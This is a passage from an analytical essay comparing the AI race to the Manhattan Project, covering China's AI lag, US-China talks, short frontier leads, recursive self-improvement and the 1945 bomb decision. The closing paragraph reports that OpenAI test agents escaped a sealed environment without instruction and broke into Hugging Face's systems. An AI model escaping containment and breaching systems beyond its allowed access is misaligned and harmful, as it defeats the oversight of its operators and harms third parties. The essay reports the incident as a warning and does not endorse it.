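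Goudsmit had to wait for an army to clear the road to Strasbourg, but anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. Benchmark scores cover only the models that companies release, though. A company that kept its best model to itself would look further behind than it was, and American companies do sometimes hold models back. Developers can also train a model for well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that countries can easily fake advances in AI, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match achievements that never happened.

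A lag of seven months also doesn't show that China could be first. A follower can copy methods that the leader has shown to work, study published research and train on the leader's outputs, and can stay a few months behind for years without being able to overtake. If the leader slowed down, the follower would catch up to where the leader was and would then have to advance on its own. Someone deciding whether to slow down mainly needs to know how quickly the follower would do that, and the lag doesn't measure it. The short time DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's o1 likewise didn't show how quickly it could advance without a leader to follow.

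But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He also said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He was giving his impression on television and defending his government's export policy. If he is right about the orders, though, China has put its long-term independence ahead of getting the most computing power now, which it probably would not do if it expected the race to end within two years.

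American policy doesn't consistently look like that of a country in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, including by allowing sales of H200s. But more recently, on 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Chips are the nearest thing AI has to a uranium separation plant. A frontier model needs many of them, in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so a serious programme is hard to hide, much as the scale of the Manhattan Project made a hidden German one implausible. Hiding one may become easier. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will, in the long run, let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Finding no large data centres would then be weak evidence that there was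 no rival, as silence was in 1940.

### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

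ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls all AI "super intelligence", so the White House's wording doesn't show that the two sides discussed AI far more capable than people.

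On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could bear directly on the second premise, because it would give each government some evidence of how careful its rival is, which no benchmark measures.

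Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

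The talks are weak evidence about China's aims. A government that was secretly racing would also want to appear cooperative, and the Soviet reaction to Nixon shows that a promise may achieve little if the other side can't check it. The talks are better evidence that checking is possible. Neither Roosevelt nor Eisenhower had a standing arrangement like this for asking the rival's officials how they tested the technology he feared.

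### When nobody checks the belief in a rival

An early sign that people have stopped checking on a rival is that nobody is assigned to do it. The Manhattan Project ran at full scale for a year before anyone organized a serious effort to find out what Germany was doing. Governments now have people who test Chinese AI models, but fewer seem to study what Chinese developers and officials intend, which is the more doubtful half of the premise. An AI company that gives China as a reason for building should be able to name the people it relies on for its view of China and say when it last asked them.

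Evidence of what a rival could do doesn't show what it is doing. Compton's memo offered only evidence of this kind, and so does the argument that China must be racing because it has the engineers and the money. The Soviet Union had both in 1958, but that didn't prove it was racing.

The standard of proof can change without anyone announcing it. In 1939 the question was whether there was reason to think Germany might build a bomb. By January 1944 Groves would not disregard that possibility until every reason for believing it had been explained away. No intelligence service could have met that standard during the war, and no Chinese statement about AI could meet it now.

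Secrecy makes all of this worse, because it keeps corrections from the people who need them. Most people who had worked on the missile gap, and nearly all who had voted on it, never saw the estimate that there were four missiles. Studies of the AI lag are public, which is an improvement, but a company may have information about its rivals that it would rather not share.

Probably the clearest sign is that good and bad news about the rival lead to the same conclusion. If China is catching up, America must hurry, and if China is far behind, America must protect its lead. In his interview of 20 November Bessent said that China was probably many years behind on chips, and that American AI companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may well be right on both points, since chips and models are different things. But a builder that would speed up in either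 case isn't basing that decision on information about the rival. It could show that the information matters by stating in advance how far behind China would have to be, or how China would have to behave, for it to slow down.

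## What is a lead worth when the technology keeps improving?

According to the third premise, a builder that really is ahead can control what happens next. Compton thought so in 1941, when he predicted that the first nation to master fission would gain a growing advantage. How much control a lead gives depends largely on what the second-place builder can do in the meantime. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons, whereas the second-best AI company today sells a model nearly as good as the best one.

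### Why the bomb had a clear first

Critical mass gave the bomb a threshold. A country with half the uranium-235 that its design needs has no bomb, but once it has enough, one aircraft can destroy a city. So the United States became the only country with the weapon on a single morning, 16 July 1945.

Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that everyone on the project knew after the Trinity test that they had succeeded, whereas AI researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI. Language models were far weaker then. AI systems have since passed many of the tests that people used to propose, but researchers still disagree.

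### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 1,505 days, a little over four years. American forecasts had varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant told Stimson that any country with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed America and Britain had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore. In 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated both dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

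Bush and Conant had reasoned from what a competent rival could do, the same approach that had led Compton to misjudge Germany. Their reasoning held for the Soviet Union because Stalin, unlike Hitler, decided to fund a full programme.

Spies shortened the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked with Peierls in Birmingham before moving to Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, passed on information independently. The Soviet leadership had its scientists copy the American design because it was known to work. The scientists were also developing their own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, and they tested it in 1951. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so the monopoly might otherwise have lasted five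 or six. Spies could not supply the plutonium, however, so the Soviet Union had to find ore and build reactors and processing plants, which took up much of the four years.

Even this long and unmistakable lead gave the United States less control than Compton had expected. The country had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin. Fear of the bomb may have stopped him from going further, but it didn't make him give up what he already controlled.

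Bombs kept improving too. On 1 November 1952, seven years after Trinity, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb more than 400 times as powerful as the Trinity device. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb nine months later and a full two-stage bomb in November 1955. The length of the second American lead, nine months or three years, therefore depends on which Soviet test one counts, and in that respect it looks more like a lead in AI. It also mattered less than the first lead, because a country that can destroy several of its enemy's cities can deter an attack even if the enemy's bombs are much larger.

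### A first place that lasts about seven weeks

AI models improve by degrees, so finding out who is first requires a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which also supplied the estimate of China's lag, combines more than fifty benchmarks into one. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results of each benchmark. If *C* is a model's capability, *d* the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, the model's expected score as a fraction of full marks is

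1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should therefore score about 50%. Epoch estimates the capability and difficulty values that best fit all known scores at once, which lets it compare two models that were never given the same test.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 later leaders up to June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

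Epoch's count exaggerates the turnover because it includes occasions when a company overtook itself. By Epoch's dates, o1 and the smaller model before it kept OpenAI in front for 194 days from September 2024. Four OpenAI models in a row then kept it in front for about seven months in 2025, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Globaia, whose online dashboard uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies up to November 2026. If that is right, a company's lead has typically lasted about three months since GPT-4 lost first place.

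Some of these leads are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data behind Epoch's count of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro still leads by 0.3 points. The margin of uncertainty around each score is more than ten points wide.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead that September with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Anthropic's model was still three points ahead on software engineering, which is arguably the more useful skill for building the next model. Astra had led for a little over two months when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The new model scored 174, and Epoch had by then revised Astra's score to 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in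 *The Epoch Brief*, describe a new method for estimating the probability that one model is better than another. It gives Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so identifying the leader can be partly a guess.

Other rankings change as quickly. Fable 5.2 replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a different index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*), and on 17 November OpenAI's next model took second place from Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

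According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point lead is worth about four months of progress, and Astra's two-point lead was worth about seven weeks.

| Lead | Length |
|---|---|
| American monopoly on the atomic bomb | 1,505 days |
| GPT-4, 2023 to 2024 | 352 days |
| OpenAI's longest run since, with four models in 2025 | about 216 days |
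| Median for the 17 leading models after GPT-4 | about 49 days |

America's nuclear monopoly lasted about seven times as long as OpenAI's run in 2025 and thirty times as long as the median model's lead. These ratios understate the difference. At 14 points a year, a four-year lead would be 56 points, slightly more than the 52 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 by Globaia's figures. To have a lead as long as America's, Anthropic would need to have Fable 5.2 while everyone else was still using GPT-4. Even then, its competitors would have a useful product, whereas a country with half a critical mass of uranium would not have a useful weapon.

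### How leads leak

Catching up is usually easier than staying in front, because followers can learn from published research, such as Google's transformer paper, and from demonstrations, such as OpenAI's o1. Companies publish less than they used to, but they can't sell a model without showing what it can do.

Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI knowing how it had built GPT-3. California law voids agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can leave one company and join another within days. At Los Alamos, the army censored the scientists' letters and restricted their travel, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

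A rival can also imitate a model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The rival doesn't have to break into anything, because the leader sells the answers. AI companies have accused competitors of distilling their models against the terms of use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reviews OpenAI's safety report for its November 2026 models, in which the company said it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. The surest protection would be to stop selling access, but that would end most of the company's income.

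The most complete leak would be theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which only the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. It reports that people generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and that reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months. A case of spying has already been reported at OpenAI, which caught an employee planting a physical bug in October 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #190*.

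Stolen weights would be worth more to a thief than Fuchs's description of the bomb was to Stalin, who had to wait four years for the plutonium. A thief with enough chips could run the model almost at once, but would need skilled people to improve it. If the owner kept improving its own models, the stolen copy would be out of date within months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a lead can provoke an attack, since a state might sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres if it expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* accepts that America could reach AGI a year or two before China, but argues that this success would set off a Chinese crash programme. The leader will only have reached AGI earlier unless it uses that time to stop its rivals or reach terms with them.

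### How a small lead could become decisive

The best reply is that AI progress may speed up. AI systems already help with AI research. If they come to do most of it, each model could help produce a better one sooner. A company a few months ahead when this recursive self-improvement began might then become impossible to catch.

This could happen without the lead getting any longer. At 14 points a year, a follower three months behind trails by about 3.5 points. If progress were ten times as fast, the same follower would trail by 35 points. Amodei compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen, while China's estimated lag is about seven months. AI research would have to go about five times as fast as it does now for seven months to contain three years' worth of progress.

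Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. They imagine capability as a series of numbered levels. People who want to race seem to assume that AI at some level would defeat everything below it, including the level just before. But winning may take a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. If one level is enough, a week's lead at the right moment could be decisive, as it could have been with the bomb. If a large gap is needed, which fits the record so far much better, a lead becomes decisive only if progress speeds up enormously or rivals stop.

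The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. It might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. They multiply three numbers:

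- the growth in the efficiency of algorithms for each unit of growth in research effort
- the growth in research effort that comes from each increase in AI capability
- the increase in capability that comes from each improvement in algorithms

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless someone keeps adding people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They take the third from Epoch's data, which imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. This makes the third number 6.5 in their units. For the feedback to sustain itself, the second number must then be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent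 more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

### The evidence from 2026

The 9 per cent figure is uncertain. Compounded over 14 points, or about a year's progress, it implies that AI makes research more than three times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a similar figure for the company itself, roughly four times. But technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If the survey is more accurate, the feedback is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

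The estimate of the threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that figure in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable reading of their numbers, but changing one disputed input could reverse it.

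Anthropic has also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries, and a company that wants investors has reasons to publish such a figure. In a November newsletter, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) reported that evaluators had found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Even if the evaluators are right, the company has also been adding chips and staff, and the argument depends on the extra speed coming from the AI.

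OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its rules, that meant a model as useful to each researcher as a very good mid-career engineer. That is a lot of help, but the threshold describes what the model can do, not how much faster OpenAI now works.

If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, the index should eventually show it. From September 2024 the best scores rose in nearly a straight line, while AI did a growing share of the programming. Fable 5.2 then scored above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to research could be accelerating progress, but that this result is a single data point. A few more like it would be much better evidence of acceleration than any company's account of its own productivity.

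Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stop. AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for experiments, which need chips. Some improvements have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. And AI might become extremely good at making training cheaper without getting much better at anything else. A company with such an AI would be far ahead in a narrow skill that gave it little power over its rivals.

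An improvement in AI also takes time to speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay, which seems especially important when a lead is small. If a better model takes six months to speed up research and competitors can match it in four, they start the next round with much the same tools. They may not even have to match it, because if the company sells its best model, their researchers can use it too.

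So a company would probably have to keep its best models to itself to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage. Companies already do this for a while. The quantum proof in Linford's title came from a research system that used an Anthropic model the public didn't have. Public rankings could therefore miss the beginning of a decisive lead. But a company that held its models back for long would give up sales, and OpenAI would also abandon its promise to put AI in as many hands as possible.

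### Staying ahead means building the next model

The United States could have stopped improving its bombs in 1945 and still kept its monopoly until 1949, because the monopoly's end depended on how fast the Soviet Union could make plutonium. An AI company that stopped improving its models while in first place would probably lose the lead within weeks or months. If its competitors kept to the trend, after a year it would be about 14 points behind, and even the best open-weight models, which trail the leading models by about four months, would have passed it.

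An AI company that argues "better us first" therefore has more to justify than the Manhattan Project did. It has to justify a series of dangerous systems, each usually more capable and more expensive than the last. A company might accept this and still think it should build, but it should count the risks of the whole series, not only those of the model it is about to train.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly claim influence over norms and policy, which is weaker than control. This argument can still hold when leads are short, since several companies can have influence at once and none of them needs to be first. But influence won't stop a competitor that ignores it. A company that relies on this argument can't also promise that AGI will go well because the company built it first.

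A company that expects recursive self-improvement to make its lead decisive is claiming the stronger version, and is preparing for something close to the position that Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk about in 2017. It would reach that position during the fastest progress anyone had seen, when it had the least time to check whether its systems were aligned and those systems were doing much of the research. Outsiders would want to know early if this was happening. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could share, such as how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company that gives recursive self-improvement as its reason to stay ahead has little excuse for not publishing these figures.

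## What would the first builder do with the lead?

If a careful builder gets there first, its lead will still be temporary. The United States had four years before anyone caught up, and an AI company might have seven weeks. The builder has to use that time to do something that leaves the world safer after the lead ends. The people who promised to do that must also be the ones who decide how the lead is used. A physicist who joined the Manhattan Project to make the world safer could keep that promise only if physicists had a say in what happened to the bomb.

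Some of them tried to get one in the summer of 1945. Germany had surrendered in May and Japan was still fighting. The scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had mostly finished their share of the work, designing reactors to make plutonium, so they had time to think about what the bomb was for.

### The Franck Report

On 11 June seven of the Chicago scientists completed a report for the government. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning.

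Franck and his colleagues expected any American lead to be short. Secrecy wouldn't preserve it, because scientists in other countries knew the basic facts. Buying up uranium wouldn't either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was almost certain to have some. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight or ten to draw level. The first Soviet test came four years later, so their estimate was much better than Groves's. Having more bombs than a rival wouldn't make America safe, since a rival that expected to be outnumbered might be tempted to strike first. If nations couldn't agree to control the bomb, the only protection they could think of was to scatter America's big cities and industries across the country.

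The report then considers two possibilities. The first is that an international agreement could work. A surprise attack might destroy the chance of one, because few countries would trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it, and then proposed to ban it. The report recommends that America instead show the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to give it up if other countries did the same. America could still use the bomb on Japan later, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

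The second possibility is that no agreement could work. A race would then begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so America would gain by delaying the demonstration. Within five or six years, newer production methods could give it a substantial stockpile, while other countries would still be guessing whether a bomb was possible. In that case America shouldn't drop the bomb or even demonstrate it.

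The desert demonstration, the part of the report people remember, belongs only to the hopeful half of the argument. Franck and colleagues admitted that the gloomy half had a problem, because without a demonstration the public might not pay for further work, and enough information might leak out to start the race anyway. Both halves still count against a surprise attack, so the argument is hard to reject on its own terms. Its weakness is that Franck and colleagues judged the bomb mainly by what would happen after the war, while the people they had to persuade were trying to end the war.

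### Why the Scientific Panel rejected a demonstration

Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, passed the report to Stimson's office on 12 June. He doubted its recommendations but urged Stimson to study it, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents. Stimson responded by asking four senior scientists for their collective view, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016). The four were Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who made up the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb.

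The panel replied on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), reporting that scientists disagreed. Those who wanted a purely technical demonstration hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken America's position in the negotiations. Others thought immediate use would save American lives, and cared more about preventing war than about banning one weapon. The panel leaned towards the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

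Franck's committee and the panel were largely answering different questions. The panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, while Franck's committee asked whether it would help nations control the bomb afterwards. An explosion on an empty island could help with control even if it didn't make Japan surrender.

The Interim Committee had already discussed a demonstration over lunch on 31 May. By later accounts, its members worried that the bomb might fail in front of the Japanese, or that Japan might move Allied prisoners into an area named in a warning. These objections were serious for a demonstration in or near Japan, but are weaker for one in an American desert. Gosling records that at that day's meeting the committee also concluded that the United States should try to keep its superiority in nuclear weapons in case relations with other countries deteriorated. This plan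 for the lead aimed to maintain it rather than use it to seek an agreement.

The panel did make one proposal that Franck's committee could have supported. It wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite suggestions for cooperation. On 21 June, according to OSTI, the Interim Committee agreed that Truman should mention at the Potsdam conference that America was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. Truman did this in a brief aside to Stalin on 24 July, but didn't ask for suggestions. Stalin had already heard about the bomb from his spies.

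### Teller's reply to Szilard

Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter to get work on the bomb started, spent that July trying to stop its use. He asked his friend Edward Teller at Los Alamos for help, and Teller refused in a letter dated 4 July.

Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, said he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He didn't believe that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, because the more decisive a weapon is, the more surely someone will use it in a real war. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, and for that the public had to understand what the next one would be like. "For this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing," he wrote. He also thought that scientists deserved no special voice in the bomb's use just because they happened to have built it. That responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, so he felt entitled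 to work only for lifting the secrecy.

Franck's committee expected a surprise attack to make the world distrust America, while Teller expected it to make the world afraid of war. Both could be right. But Teller didn't discuss a problem with his view. The public was supposed to decide how to use the bomb, yet they would first hear of it after the government had already used it, and people in Hiroshima would die so that everyone else could learn how dangerous war had become.

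Teller later gave an interviewer a less flattering explanation, that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating Szilard's petition by saying that scientists had no business using political pressure of that kind. He was ashamed of having given up what he called "the right intention", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice in favour of military use less than three weeks before the date on Teller's letter. The panel also wrote in that advice that scientists have "no proprietary rights" in such matters and no special competence to settle them, though in practice this restraint was expected mostly of scientists who disagreed with the government.

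### The petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard's first petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated 3 July, was stricter than the one people now quote. He collected 59 signatures for it but never submitted it. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which is dated 17 July. They ask Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he has published detailed surrender terms and Japan has refused them. Even then, they ask him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

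The petition begins with the reason the signers had joined the project. Until recently they had feared that Germany would attack the United States with atomic bombs, and that the only defence might be a counterattack "by the same means". Frisch and Peierls had made the same deterrence argument. Germany's defeat had averted the danger of a German attack, and Szilard drew the conclusion that Frisch and Peierls had left open. He added that America's lead brought "the obligation of restraint", because a country that used the bomb first would find it harder to bring the bomb under control later.

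Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the laboratory, had section chiefs show the questions to members of their groups. Voters put the number of their choice in an envelope, and about two-thirds of the academic staff polled took part. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
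| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
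| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People can cite this poll in support of Franck, because 83 per cent chose some kind of demonstration, or in support of the panel, because 61 per cent chose one of the two options that begin with military action. The right interpretation depends on what voters understood by "a military demonstration in Japan". Some may have pictured the bombing of a naval base after a warning. Someone could also argue that Hiroshima was such a demonstration, and that Japan had three days to surrender before the second bomb, though I suspect few of the 69 had this in mind. The clearest result is that only 15 per cent wanted the bomb used in whatever way was most effective militarily, and only 13 per cent wanted no military use at all.

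### Who decided in 1945

The scientists' views made little difference. General Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. At Oak Ridge, where the project separated uranium, many people signed before the army stopped the circulation on security grounds. Secrecy also limited who could object, since most of the project's workers didn't know they were making a bomb.

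Officials who objected had no more influence on the decision. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, wrote on 27 June that Japan should have some preliminary warning. He didn't ask Truman to give up the bomb, and his memorandum changed nothing. Helping to build the bomb didn't guarantee an ally a lasting say in its use either. Britain and the United States had agreed at Quebec that neither would use it on anyone else without the other's consent, but Burr shows that in June the Interim Committee recommended cancelling that clause.

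It isn't even clear that Truman really decided to use the bomb. In his report to Truman that April, Groves had written that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", although Frisch and Peierls had been worried about Germany. Historians disagree about how much choice this left him. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice, while Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that the bomb should be used. Robert Norris calls Truman's decision one "not to override previous plans". Alex Wellerstein goes furthest, arguing that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society.

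The physicists handed the bomb to an organisation that had its own plans, and by the time they asked what those plans were, the target committee had been meeting for weeks. Their purpose was defeated this way rather than in an argument, and anyone who builds something for a stated purpose should worry about the same thing.

### What the United States did with its lead

Stimson had considered using the lead as a bargaining chip. In May 1945 he wrote in his diary that America held "a royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow. On 6 June he and Truman agreed that any partnership with the Soviet Union on atomic energy should depend on settling disputes over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. They would be trading a concession on the bomb for concessions on other matters, which is a different aim from using the lead to make the bomb safe.

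The United States made its serious attempt to prevent an arms race in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to disarm first and discuss controls later, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The American monopoly lasted more than two and a half years longer, but the United States never found another way to use it that might have prevented a race.

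The Franck committee might have blamed the failure of the Baruch Plan on the bombing of Hiroshima. But Stalin had his own bomb programme and spies, and it's doubtful that a demonstration on a barren island would have persuaded him to accept foreign inspectors. The failure matters for AI whichever explanation is right, because the United States was the only country with the bomb and had years to use its lead, yet it could not get the Soviet Union, the one rival that mattered, to sign.

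### Why AI has no single demonstration

Franck's proposal assumed that a single explosion would show everyone what the bomb was. It's hard to think of an equivalent for AI, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI models and each new one does somewhat more than the last. If a company demonstrated its latest model to the United Nations, many of the delegates would already have something similar on their phones.

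Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, explains the difference through what the American military calls "surety", the requirement that nuclear weapons be safe, secure and under positive control. The armed forces guard the weapons and build in devices to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies distribute their products as widely as they can, and most of the harm Gibbons fears would come after release, when somebody uses a model to attack a network or develop a biological weapon. She argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons, but she isn't sure that is possible. A company that kept its model under guard would earn nothing from the public and couldn't show the public much, whereas a country can still threaten an enemy with a guarded bomb.

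She also compares the people in charge. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but Congress can impeach a president and officers can refuse an illegal order. She finds no comparable checks on an AI company's chief executive, and cites a New Yorker profile in which one of Altman's former colleagues doubts that he should have "his finger on the button".

### Restricted releases

Restricted release is probably the closest AI companies have come to using a lead carefully. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software weaknesses, to selected organisations instead of the public. This was meant to let those organisations repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

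This satisfies the fourth premise better than most things AI companies do. It uses the extra time to improve safety through a mechanism one can describe, and it doesn't depend on a rival's goodwill. How much it achieves depends on how long defenders take to find and repair a weakness, and how long it is until somebody releases an equally capable model without restrictions. If the best open-weight models trail by four to eight months, defenders have roughly that long before anyone can run such a model on their own machines. A large software company can repair a lot in four months, but a hospital that rarely updates its computers might repair very little.

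The safety also doesn't last, because the next model will find weaknesses that this one missed, and the process has to start again. And the company chooses whom to trust. Restraint at the frontier was brief, because by June Anthropic was publicly selling Claude Fable 5, which had reached first place in the rankings.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently. On 1 September 2026 it classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety rules. Two days later it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and said that ChatGPT's paying users would have it within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers has the full capability. OpenAI can therefore sell the model while withholding its dangerous capabilities, which nobody could do with a bomb. However, the restriction works only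 as long as the refusals do, and a few days is too short for defenders to accomplish much, so OpenAI seems to have used its lead mainly to sell Astra.

### The Hugging Face incident as a warning

Teller thought that the public would learn from seeing the bomb used. Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to convince governments and small enough to survive. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best candidate so far. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Without instructions from anyone at OpenAI, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information they needed for their task.

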